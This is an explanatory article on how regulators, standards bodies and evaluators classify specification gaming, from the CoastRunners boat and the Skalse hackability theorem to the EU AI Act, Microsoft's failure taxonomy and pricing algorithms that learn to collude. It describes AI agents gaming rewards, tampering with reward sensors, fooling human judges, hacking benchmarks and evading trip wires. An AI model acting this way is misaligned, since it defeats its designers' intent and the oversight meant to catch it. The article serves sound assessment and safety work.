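# How regulators and standards bodies categorize specification gaming

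## What specification gaming is, and which documents assessors work from

Specification gaming is behaviour by an AI system that satisfies the letter of an objective in a way its designers did not intend. In a well-known case from 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent, a program that chooses actions in some environment, to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim to be finishing the course quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and nothing directly for progress round the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, reports that the agent's average score was 20 per cent above that of human players, even though its boat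 caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way.

Since then, lawmakers, standards bodies and safety evaluators have written many documents relevant to such behaviour, but they disagree about what kind of problem it is. This disagreement affects the work of assessors, meaning the auditors, test laboratories, evaluators and regulators who check AI systems against those documents.

### Objective, reward and proxy

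An objective is a goal as stated to the system. In reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method used to train the boat, the objective is a reward function, a rule that gives the agent a number for what it does. Training pushes the agent to make that number as large as possible. Designers usually find it hard to write what they want as such a rule, so they pick a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. OpenAI's team used the game's score as a proxy, assuming it would reflect the goal of finishing the race, but in the lagoon the boat could raise its score without finishing. Proxies are also common outside games. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists several: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passed unit tests (small automatic checks on a piece of software) for working code.

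In the DeepMind essay *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) defined the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They had collected around 60 examples. One agent was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over. Another learned a grasping task from people who judged its attempts on camera, and it hovered its hand between the camera and the object so that it seemed to be holding the object. A simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which the simulator's faulty physics allowed.

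The fault lies in the reward function in the Lego case, the human judge in the grasping case, and the simulated world in the walking case. Krakovna and colleagues therefore use "task specification" to cover the training environment as well as the reward. An assessor who read only the walking robot's reward function might find nothing wrong with it.

An unexpected solution is not necessarily specification gaming. Krakovna and colleagues place such solutions on a spectrum, with the flipped block at one end and Move 37 at the other. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, and the move astonished experts and was pivotal in the game. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of surprise apart. They add that finding a loophole is a good sign if a researcher only wants to know how strong a learning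 algorithm is. Whether a solution counts as gaming depends on what the designers intended, so an assessor needs evidence of that intent other than the score.

Many authors call specification gaming "reward hacking". *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes from machine learning research, treats the two terms as equivalent and divides the cases by whether the agent exploited a flawed reward or broke a constraint that its developers thought the environment imposed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) notes that some writers confine "reward hacking" to training, while others apply it to any exploitation of an evaluation function, even after training. "Specification gaming" is the safer general term, with "reward hacking" used for the gaming of a reward signal or score.

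### Error, attack and the wrongly learned goal

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues count an action as specification gaming if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly under the evaluation function. They found that every frontier model they tested did this in most of their eight settings.

Ordinary error doesn't meet the second part of the definition. A boat that runs aground and stays there fails to do what its designers wanted, but it also loses points, so anyone watching the score will notice. The boat in the lagoon looks like an excellent racer to someone who sees only the score.

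Specification gaming differs from an outside attack, in which somebody might poison the training data or hide instructions in a document that the system will read. Nobody had compromised the boat's model, and the loophole was in the game from the start. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which presents a set of small test environments, classes reward gaming as a problem of specification and resistance to adversaries as a problem of robustness. The distinction is harder to see when the loophole is itself a security vulnerability. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic-optimization system whose designers have implicitly assumed that the routing infrastructure has no such vulnerabilities. A sufficiently clever agent could find one and exploit it for reward, breaching the infrastructure without any outside attacker.

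Researchers use the term goal misgeneralization for cases where a system learns the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a game in which the player dodges obstacles and enemies. The agent was rewarded only for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the coin was moved, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, because it had learned to go right. The reward was correct, but the training levels were too uniform. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of them made the agent much more likely to pursue it.

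A second experiment suggests how an assessor might distinguish specification gaming from goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order and had learned to do so by following an expert bot. When paired with a bot that took the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot too, while its reward fell further below zero. When its view was turned upside down, the agent got stuck, which is a loss of capability rather than pursuit of a wrong goal. An agent that games its specification scores well by its designers' rule while it misbehaves, whereas an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores badly. An assessor who applies the original scoring rule in new situations therefore has a fair chance of catching the agent that ran past the coin, but no chance of catching the boat.

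Reward hacking and goal misgeneralization can occur in one system, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out, and specialists disagree about how to classify some behaviours. That paper says reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with whatever produces its reward, can count as a kind of goal misgeneralization. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) treats it as a special case of reward hacking. Some models diagnosed pneumonia by recognizing scans from hospitals where pneumonia was common. Rogero counts this as reward hacking, but the models did much worse on unfamiliar scans, so misgeneralization seems at least as good a description.

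### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues gave reward hacking its first formal definition. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and its return is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect by following it, with later rewards discounted. Every policy thus has two returns, one by the proxy and one by the true reward. The proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy return while lowering the true return. In symbols, with J₁ for the true return and J₂ for the proxy return, the pair is hackable if the set of policies under consideration contains some π and π′ such that

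J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

The paper's example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy reward assigns 1 to a clean attic and 0 to the other rooms.

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 0 | 2 |
| Clean the attic only | 1 | 1 |

The proxy is hackable because a robot that cleans the attic instead of the bedroom and the kitchen scores one point higher on it but leaves its owner with one fewer clean room.

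Now suppose the proxy gives a reward of 1 each for cleaning the attic and the bedroom, and leaves out only the kitchen. As long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy is unhackable. Switching from one set of cleaned rooms to another never raises the proxy reward while lowering the value to the owner. Roughly, leaving things out is harmless when everything omitted, taken together, matters no more than any single thing that remains.

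But the proxy becomes hackable if the robot may toss a coin to decide what to clean. Always cleaning the kitchen gives a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. Cleaning the attic on heads and nothing on tails averages 0.5 by both measures. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy return while halving the true return.

Skalse and colleagues proved that proxy reward functions are almost always hackable. Call a reward function trivial if it gives every policy the same return, and call two reward functions equivalent if they rank all the policies in the same order. The theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that the set includes some policy along with every policy reached by slightly changing its action probabilities. On such a set, two non-trivial reward functions are unhackable only if they are equivalent. A useful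 proxy would therefore have to rank all the policies exactly as the true reward does, and a designer who had one would have little need for a proxy.

The reason is that a policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, where each weight is how often the agent takes a given action in a given state. If policies are drawn as points on a map, the lines joining points of equal return are straight and parallel because the sum is linear. When the proxy's lines run at an angle to the true reward's lines, some step from any interior point raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Such a step is absent only when the two sets of lines coincide and both returns rise in the same direction.

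The result assumes a finite number of states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and the agent's action. It still holds if one considers only policies that come close to the best achievable return, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. It fails for a finite set of policies, such as the set of all deterministic ones. If at least two policies in such a set behave differently, every true reward has some non-trivial proxy that is unhackable and not equivalent to it. But a designer may have chosen a different proxy, like the robot's reward for the attic.

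Skalse and colleagues call their own definition of hackability "arguably too strict". Under it, a proxy is hackable if it misranks any pair of policies, including pairs that training would never reach. They remark that a dishwashing agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning its job, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing score would undervalue that. They also stress that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, offers a later definition. It starts with a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy is hackable if the policy that scores best on it earns less true reward than the base policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as the less strict of the two.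 I think most auditors would say it also suits assessment better, because it supplies a baseline.

 By that baseline the boat is a plain case, since it outscored the human players and never finished the race they were finishing.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned reward functions are almost certainly hackable, so developers should treat training on them as a way to produce a candidate policy and validate that policy before deploying it. This advice holds regardless of the dispute over strictness. Validation that reuses the training proxy would repeat the proxy's errors.

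### What force a document has

An assessor who suspects gaming needs more than the score, including a statement of what the designers intended, the test data, and perhaps the code. Whether the developer has to hand these over depends on the kind of document the assessor works from. For example, an assessor might think that a company's software for ranking job applicants, sold in the European Union, reached its accuracy figure by a shortcut.

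The EU's AI Act imposes legal requirements on "high-risk" systems, a class that includes many used in hiring. Article 74 of the European Commission's consolidated text gives market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that police products on sale, full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data sets, so far as their tasks require it. They get the source code only on a reasoned request and under two conditions: they need it to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and they have exhausted tests and audits based on the data and documentation, or found them insufficient. Specification gaming could well meet both conditions, because the documentation may describe the intended behaviour and the system may score very well on the test data. Private auditors do not have these powers.

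A harmonised standard turns the general requirements of an EU law into technical detail. A company may comply in another way, but if it uses the standard, it gains what the European Commission's *General FAQ* calls the presumption of conformity. The authorities must then prove that the system breaks the law, whereas otherwise the company would have to show that it complies. Article 40, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, grants this presumption only for standards whose references the EU has published in its Official Journal, and only to the extent that the standard covers the requirement in question. Conformity with a standard that has no clause on specification gaming does not show whether a system games its specification.

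Such standards have been slow to arrive. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, amended the AI Act in July 2026, and its recitals give the delay as one reason. The first standard to appear, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC, the European standards bodies that wrote it, announced it the same month in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The announcement calls the standard harmonised but mentions no reference to it in the Official Journal. The Commission decides whether to grant that reference after reviewing the published standard.

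A certifiable management standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001:2023, covers how an organization manages its AI work. The organization hires an auditor under contract and must show its procedures and records to be certified. The certificate does not show whether a particular model got its score through specification gaming. It also does not establish compliance with the AI Act. The Commission asked for a separate European standard because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match those of the quality management system that the Act requires.

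Technical reports have even less authority. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, publishes them to "inform rather than specify requirements", so an assessor could not fail anyone under a technical report, even one that described the boat in detail.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary and binds only the developers who sign it. It would concern the developer of the large model underneath the hiring company's software more than the company itself. An assessor can hold a signatory to its commitments, but according to the Commission's FAQ, only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity. Developers who do not sign must still meet their obligations under the law.

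Industry lists, such as a catalogue of common vulnerabilities that a professional group maintains, have the least authority. An assessor can't use one to demand anything unless a customer has written it into a contract. These lists can still be influential, because testers who have only a week tend to look for what is on them.

### Six framings

Each of these documents, binding or not, puts specification gaming in a category, and that category frames the behaviour. Even a catalogue entry involves such a choice. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, lists the boat from OpenAI's video game under "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". It labels the incident unintentional and post-deployment, although OpenAI was running an experiment.

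Ethics principles treat specification gaming as a failure to build human values into a system. Quality and functional safety standards treat it as a product that does not do its job, or a safety function that nobody can rely on. Financial and competition authorities have treated it as misconduct, asking who is responsible when an algorithm learns to manipulate a market or keep prices high. The EU's rules for the most advanced models classify it as a systemic risk, meaning harm on a scale that could affect the public at large. Evaluators treat it as a measurement fault, since a model that cheats on a test makes the test result invalid. Security guidance groups it with intrusions, hijacked agents and abused permissions.

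The choice of category determines who assesses the system, which test they use, and what counts as failure. A quality engineer who checks products against their written specification will pass the boat if the specification says "maximize the score". An evaluator who reads the record of the run will see what the boat did in the lagoon and disregard the score, but someone else decides whether the boat may be deployed. A security tester will look for an attacker and find none.

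## 2016 to 2021: ethics principles and the first lists of AI failures

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which put specification gaming on the technical agenda, treated it as a kind of accident, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from poor design. The paper set out five research problems about accidents. Two of these, reward hacking and harmful side effects, arise when the designer specifies the wrong objective, so even a perfect learner with unlimited data would do harm. The other three were supervision too expensive to give often, risky experiments during learning, and behaviour in unfamiliar surroundings.

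"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an office-cleaning robot as its running example. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no messes, it might switch off its vision, cover a mess with something opaque, or hide from people who could tell it about new ones. If it is rewarded for each mess it cleans, it may make new messes to clean.

### Six causes and ten countermeasures

Amodei and colleagues argued that cases of reward hacking share general causes, and they listed six that make the right objective hard for anyone to choose. They were responding to an objection they anticipated, that each case is a separate mistake and designers should simply choose better objectives.

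| Cause | How it lets gaming in | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Partially observed goals | The agent sees the world through imperfect sensors, so designers reward what the sensors show | The robot closes its eyes and sees no mess |
| Complicated systems | More code and more available strategies mean more chances of a workable exploit | An agent could in principle run arbitrary code from inside Super Mario |
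| Abstract rewards | A learned model has to judge whether the agent has met some concept, and certain inputs fool it | A neural network gives a very high score to a misleading input |
| Goodhart's law | A measure that tracked success stops tracking it under strong optimization | A robot rewarded for using cleaning supplies pours bleach down the drain |
| Feedback loops | Part of the objective reinforces itself | Software shows popular adverts in larger type, so a brief burst of clicks becomes permanent dominance |
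| Environmental embedding | Something physical computes the reward, and the agent can tamper with it | A board-game agent alters the sensor that counts the score |

If gaming comes from causes like these and not only from incompetence, an assessor has to examine the system as well as the designers' training and procedures. That means checking what the system's sensors miss, what computes the score, and whether the agent can reach whatever computes it.

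Some of the paper's ten countermeasures change the reward. Designers could cap it, combine several rewards, train it in advance and then freeze it, or make the reward function an agent that searches for high-scoring behaviour people would reject. Others limit what the agent can know or do. Designers could prevent it from learning how its reward is generated, penalize any plan to overwrite the reward function, make it indifferent to certain variables, or isolate it from the reward signal by careful engineering. They could also make the learned parts of the system more resistant to misleading inputs. Amodei and colleagues noted weaknesses in several of these ideas. A cap would not stop a robot from closing its eyes, several rewards can fail together, and even careful engineers will miss some bugs.

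The tenth countermeasure, the trip wire, is probably the most useful to an assessor. Developers leave a plausible loophole that a well-behaved agent would not use, monitor it, and stop the agent if the agent uses it. This produces evidence of gaming that doesn't depend on the score. According to the paper, however, a capable agent might recognize the trip wire, avoid it, and misbehave elsewhere in a less obvious way.

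These ideas were preliminary, and the paper called for experiments. A year later, Leike and colleagues included reward gaming among their small test environments. Two standard learning algorithms became quite good at raising the visible reward but failed the specification tests. The researchers expected this because neither algorithm had a way to deal with the problem. A rudimentary technical test already existed when most of the ethics documents below came out.

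Amodei and colleagues also predicted that reward hacking would become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, offers some evidence. It attributes 526 failures to the agents themselves and classes 15.4 per cent of them as reward hacking. The share varied widely with the set-up. GPT-5.5 gamed the task in 24 per cent of its failures when it ran inside one agent program, Codex, and in 57 per cent inside another, Terminus, while Claude Opus 4.7 made no attempts. These figures show that reward hacking still occurs in complex settings, but not that it has become more common. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns against inferring a general effect of scale from comparisons between models.

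### What the ethics documents name

Within six months, the argument appeared in an ethics document, *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016). More than a hundred contributors wrote this draft for public comment for the IEEE Global Initiative, part of a professional association of engineers. Its chapter on future, highly capable AI cites Amodei and colleagues and warns about systems whose objective function is wrong or imprecise. One example is a system with incentives to seize control of its "reward channel". That example describes reward tampering almost by name, and the broader warning covers other specification gaming in general terms.

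However, *Ethically Aligned Design* discusses the problem in a chapter on artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, which limits the chapter's use because a team building advert software would have little reason to look there. Amodei and colleagues had illustrated the same problem with an office robot and advert software, and had argued that people don't need extreme scenarios about superintelligence to discuss accidents productively.

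The IEEE draft recommends that developers make systems "safe by design", so that they would behave well even without restraints, and treat trip wires and monitors as a fallback. It also recommends that organizations set up review boards and agree in advance which events trigger a special review. One suggested trigger, a system "dramatically outperforming expectations", suits specification gaming unusually well because it makes a surprisingly good score a reason to look closer. But the draft proposes these boards only for projects that aim at very capable and autonomous systems, which excludes the CoastRunners boat.

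Another chapter of the 2016 draft recommends that engineers be able to trace the computations behind a result, much as investigators use an aircraft's flight recorder. This recommendation anticipates transcript review, but its stated purpose is to explain results that turned out questionable or dangerous, and a gamed score may not appear to be either.

Later versions of the IEEE Global Initiative's *Ethically Aligned Design* moved away from the technical point. In 2016 the chapter's lead issue measured capability by the power to optimize complex objective functions. The December 2017 version referred instead to performing with greater autonomy, according to a summary by Explore AI Ethics (2017). The First Edition, published in 2019, left out the whole chapter "for timing reasons". Under its general principles, developers should provide evidence of "effectiveness and fitness for purpose" and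 treat human well-being as a primary criterion of success. Well-being measures can correct a narrow goal such as profit, although each measure is also a proxy. Amodei and colleagues similarly hoped that several rewards would be harder to game than one.

In April 2019, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel set up by the European Commission, presented its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* after receiving more than 500 comments on a draft. The guidelines call for AI to be lawful, ethical and robust, and list seven requirements under these aims: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, environmental and societal well-being, and accountability. Specification gaming is not named in these headings, though oversight and robustness both imply some protection against it.

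The group's assessment list turns the requirements into questions for developers. According to the European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, more than 350 stakeholders took part in the pilot that led to the list's revision. An online extract, *Human Agency and Oversight*, reproduces questions on general safety. They cover whether developers have defined risks and risk metrics, measure risks continuously, have identified threats such as "design faults", and have considered malicious or inappropriate use. A badly specified reward is a design fault, so an assessor could raise it there, although the wording does not prompt this.

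Definitions from the period help explain why. *R&I enabling artificial intelligence* reproduces the expert group's definition, in which people design systems that act "given a complex goal". This treats the goal as already settled, whereas specification gaming begins with how someone wrote the goal down. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose AI principles date from 2019, later adopted a broader definition. AI4People's *Towards an Ethics by Design Approach for AI* (2024) cites the November 2023 version, which covers both explicit and implicit objectives. An assessor using that version could reasonably ask what a system is implicitly pursuing, although the definition does not require anyone to answer.

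### A cleaning robot before an ethics assessor

Suppose a company rewards its office robot for seeing no messes, and an assessor asks the usual ethics questions. The company answers them all truthfully. The robot's purpose is to keep the office clean. The company consulted the staff, who asked for quiet hours and no filming. The facilities manager is accountable for the robot, receives a daily count of messes and can stop it with a button. Then the robot learns to cover spills with mats. The count falls to zero and the floor looks tidy, so the manager has no reason to press the button.

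The stated purpose did not help because the robot was never trained on it. The Commission's later guidance on the EU's legal definition of AI distinguishes a system's external purpose from its internal objectives and says the two may differ, according to Fox Rothschild's *The European Commission recently issued a formula for identifying Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025). Oversight failed because the manager relied on a count and a view of the floor that the robot could alter, much as the hovering robot hand fooled its human judges. Accountability determines who is responsible for the stains once someone finds them under a mat.

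An assessor would need different information to catch the robot's exploit. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that any report of reward hacking state whether the system could inspect its tests or scoring code, how many independent runs there were, what rule decided that something was an exploit, and whether the behaviour continued after the loophole was closed. To establish the last of these, someone has to take away the mats and run the robot again, because an interview can't supply the answer.

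Defenders of ethics assessment can reasonably reply that its questions come early. EU Grants' *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021), which applies the expert group's requirements to research projects, tells applicants to identify and address potential negative impacts at early stages. A bad objective is easy to change before training, while an evaluator who arrives afterward can only report the resulting behavior. If the company had planned to reward the robot for using cleaning supplies, any cleaner in the consultation could have pointed out that the robot would be rewarded for pouring bleach down the drain.

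Consultation works for Goodhart's law and for partially observed goals, because a person who knows the job can describe the gap between the measure and the purpose. It works much less well for complicated systems. No consultation would have predicted that a simulator's physics would let a walking robot slide along with its legs hooked together. Even in the first two cases, the people consulted have to know what the reward is. A cleaner would agree to the goal of "a clean office" and object only on learning that the reward is based on bleach consumption. The assessor should therefore ask which quantity training will maximize, and how it could rise even if the system fails at its purpose.

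*Operational ethics guidelines on use cases related to human behaviour and cognition* (Bayerl et al., 2026) found that the EU list's categories are still well reflected in how practitioners discuss AI ethics. It also found that people attached the same component to different principles. Accuracy, for example, came up under both human oversight and avoiding harm. When accuracy falls under two principles, a suspiciously good accuracy figure could easily go unexamined because no one is specifically responsible for it.

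### Microsoft divides failures by intent

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a joint effort by Microsoft and Harvard, gave engineers a list of failures that included specification gaming, under the name reward hacking. It divides the failures by whether an attacker causes them. Eleven are intentional, such as poisoning training data or stealing a model. In the six unintentional failures, the system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". The first of these is reward hacking, defined as a mismatch between the stated reward and the true one.

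In trials of an early version, software developers and lawyers tended to think of every machine learning failure as a traditional attack, such as data theft. The division into separate lists made it clear that a system can also fail with no attacker present.

However, the taxonomy treats the two lists very differently. For each attack, it identifies whether confidentiality, integrity or availability is compromised and discusses whether the attacker is misusing access. For all six unintentional failures, it gives the same entry, "safety of the system". Its scenario for reward hacking is a single sentence linking to a collection of examples begun by Victoria Krakovna. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes some of the collection's entries, including a program that returned an empty list because an empty list counts as sorted,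 and another that deleted the file containing the target output. An engineer could learn a lot about gaming from the collection, but not how to rate its severity or whom to tell.

Microsoft's security procedures widened the gap between the treatment of intentional and accidental failures. Siva Kumar and colleagues report that the company changed its software development process to give engineers a threat model (a structured way to look for threats before release) and incident responders a standard way to classify vulnerabilities. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote the accompanying "bug bar", which staff use to decide how urgent a flaw is. They acknowledge that the underlying research also covers accidental failures, but the bug bar "focuses entirely on intentional/malicious behaviors".

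Security engineers were thus responsible for poisoned data, stolen models and doctored inputs, and had a procedure for ranking them. Reward hacking had no rating in the bug bar and was in effect left to the data scientists and engineers who built the system, often the same people who had chosen the reward. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (2019), by the same authors, says that security engineers and data scientists rarely share skills, and offers questions to get the two groups talking. One is how a team would notice wrong outputs that trigger no error report. That question applies well to the CoastRunners boat, but it appears in a passage about poisoned data, where a reader would be thinking of an attacker.

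Microsoft could assign a problem to another team when it had one in mind. For example, the guide classes membership inference, which means working out whether someone's record was in the training data, as a privacy issue and leaves the response to the privacy staff.

Testing tools followed the same pattern, with one exception. Microsoft's *Best practices for AI security risk management* (2021) announced a new release of Counterfit, a tool for attacking a company's own models. The announcement lists the attacks evasion, model inversion, model inference and model extraction, and adds common corruptions such as noisy images, which come from the list of unintentional failures. It does not list reward hacking. A tester can blur an image automatically and count the new errors, but a test for gaming needs someone to state what the designers intended.

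Guidance on responsible AI also adopted the division. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) cites Microsoft's taxonomy and gives reward hacking as an example of unintentional failure. It adds another area of failure, in which a system's objectives don't adequately specify values. This connects the ethical concern to the technical one more closely than the EU questions do.

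Dividing failures by intent becomes awkward when an agent does what an attacker would do. According to the taxonomy, seven of its eleven intentional attacks break no traditional rule of access, so the attacks are grouped by their human adversary. In the eleventh, a person exploits a software bug, such as a buffer overflow, in code that the system depends on. Amodei and colleagues had opened their discussion of reward hacking with an agent that finds a buffer overflow in its own reward function. The bug could be the same in both cases, but only the person's exploit would have counted as a security incident under the 2019 bug bar.

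Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) follows the 2019 work with a taxonomy for both security professionals and machine learning engineers. Threat modelling in Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* covers real-world failures as well as adversarial exploits, so it could include a bug that the agent finds by itself.

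## 2017 to 2025: financial and competition authorities on algorithms that learn misconduct

The law on markets also divides conduct by intent. A cartel is based on an agreement, and manipulation is normally deliberate. Trading and pricing algorithms complicate this division because they may learn either kind of conduct simply because it is profitable. From 2017 onward, financial and competition authorities treated that possibility as misconduct. This gave them someone to hold responsible but left open whether anyone had committed an offence.

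### How a pricing program learns to collude

Suppose two rival shops each hand their pricing to a learning program and reward it with profit. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated this situation with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of estimated values. Each row of the table is a situation, here the two prices charged in the previous period, and each column is a price the program could charge next. With 15 possible prices there are 225 situations and 3,375 cells. After charging price p in situation s and earning a profit π, the program updates one cell:

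new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [π + δ × best Q in the next situation]

Here α sets how quickly new experience displaces old, and δ sets how much future profit counts. The programs first choose prices at random, then increasingly choose the price with the highest value.

Collusion arises from the last term. Undercutting a rival brings a good profit at once, but it leads to a situation in which the rival has just lost customers. If the rival's program has learned to respond with a low price, that situation has a low value, which reduces the value in the cell for undercutting. Keeping the price high then has the higher value. Nobody wrote a rule about punishing rivals, and the programs exchanged no messages.

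Calvano and colleagues measured the result as a profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A gain of 0 per cent means full competition and a gain of 100 per cent means a perfect cartel. Each experiment had 1,000 sessions, and nearly all of them ran until the programs' strategies had stayed the same for 100,000 periods. The average gain was between 70 and 90 per cent across a wide range of learning settings. At the settings the researchers examined most closely, it was 85 per cent with two firms, 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four.

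High prices alone don't prove collusion, since programs that had learned badly might also charge too much. The researchers therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in response, and both prices then rose back, mostly within five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the response made the original cut unprofitable. When the researchers lowered δ to 0.35, so that future profit counted for little, the gain fell to 16 per cent, and the coarse price grid could account for most of that.

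It is less clear whether this would happen in real shops. At typical settings the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which would take years if a period lasted a few minutes, although profits began to rise much earlier. Firms could train their programs in simulation first, but what a program learns with one rival transfers poorly to another. When the researchers paired trained programs with new rivals, the gain dropped from 85 to about 20 per cent. It then recovered to somewhat below its earlier level in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

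### Whose intention the program defeats

If the shop wanted as much profit as it could earn by competing, its reward left out the requirement to compete, and the program exploited the omission. This is specification gaming in the same sense as the boat in the lagoon. But the shop's owner may have wanted profit by any means and be content with the result. In that case, the reward specified what the owner wanted, and the program defeated the intention of the legislature or the shop's customers instead.

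In Skalse and colleagues' terms, whether an algorithm that learns to coordinate with rivals is gaming its reward depends on whose return counts as the true one. An owner who is content with the result treats profit as the true return, which leaves no gap to exploit, but the gap is large if the public's return is the true one. An assessor could start with the firm's compliance policy. If the policy forbids coordination with rivals, the firm has stated an intention that the algorithm's reward omits.

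The fit is looser still for one of the two mechanisms that *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) identifies in simulated financial markets. The simulated traders receive information about an asset's value, but large orders move the price and reveal that information, so the traders earn more if they all trade cautiously. Every trader ran the same Q-learning program, and each experiment had 1,000 sessions. The programs earned more than they would have under competition, "without agreement, communication, or intent".

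When prices carried clear information, the programs learned to retaliate against large movements away from the expected price by trading aggressively, which reduced everyone's profits. When random trading obscured that information, they did not learn to retaliate. If an aggressive order did badly by chance, the program gave it a low value, stopped trying it and so never corrected the value. All the programs became cautious, which is profitable when they all do it. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity". The programs score very well, but they do so by overlooking strategies that could have earned each of them more, not by finding a loophole.

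Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asks how there can be secret agreements without agreements, or wrongdoing without intent. The dispute is partly about words, because economists use "collusion" for any scheme of rewards and punishments that keeps prices above the competitive level. The objection is stronger against "artificial stupidity", which involves no punishment. Dou and colleagues describe their study as a proof of concept, and their sessions took between about 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle.

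### Petrol stations in Germany

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines a real market, German petrol retail, after pricing software became widely available in 2017. No public record showed which stations had adopted the software. According to a 2023 summary of the same title by two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov, the team looked for abrupt changes in how often a station changed its prices, how fast it responded to competitors, and how it reacted to shocks in crude oil prices and in local weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these four behaviours changed within four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017.

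Stations that expected higher margins might have been more likely to buy the software, which would have exaggerated the software's effect. To correct for this, the team predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. By this estimate, adoption raised margins by roughly 15 per cent, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and were then almost 40 per cent higher than in markets where none had.

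The contrast with local monopolies is the most informative result, because software that merely forecast demand better should have helped a monopolist too. In markets where every station had adopted the software, stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This pattern resembles the retaliation in the simulations.

The researchers inferred which stations had adopted the software, which they never saw. They could not tell whether neighbouring stations had bought the same product. If they had, a common supplier might have coordinated their behaviour. Clark and Ershov also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the companies concerned. The study shows that competition probably weakened, but it doesn't establish that a program learned to collude by itself.

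### What the authorities wrote

In 2017 the OECD held a roundtable on algorithms and collusion. The Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2017) counted nine official papers, including submissions from the EU, the UK and the US. In 2018 Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, called for more monitoring before any change in the law. A British expert panel wrote in 2019 that a new legal approach might be needed if more evidence emerged that algorithms were coordinating on their own.

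The OECD's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition in G7 Jurisdictions* (2025) found that many authorities had prioritized market studies, consultations and awareness raising. It also says that firms' accountability for autonomous algorithms "remains largely unresolved in some jurisdictions" because there are no precedents.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors threats to the whole financial system, published the clearest official description of specification gaming in finance in April 2025. *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes how future trading models with more autonomy might "learn that stress events increase their opportunity to make profit" and take steps to make those events more likely. They might also facilitate collusion or manipulation "without the human manager's intention or awareness". The document does not use the terms "specification gaming"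 or "reward hacking".

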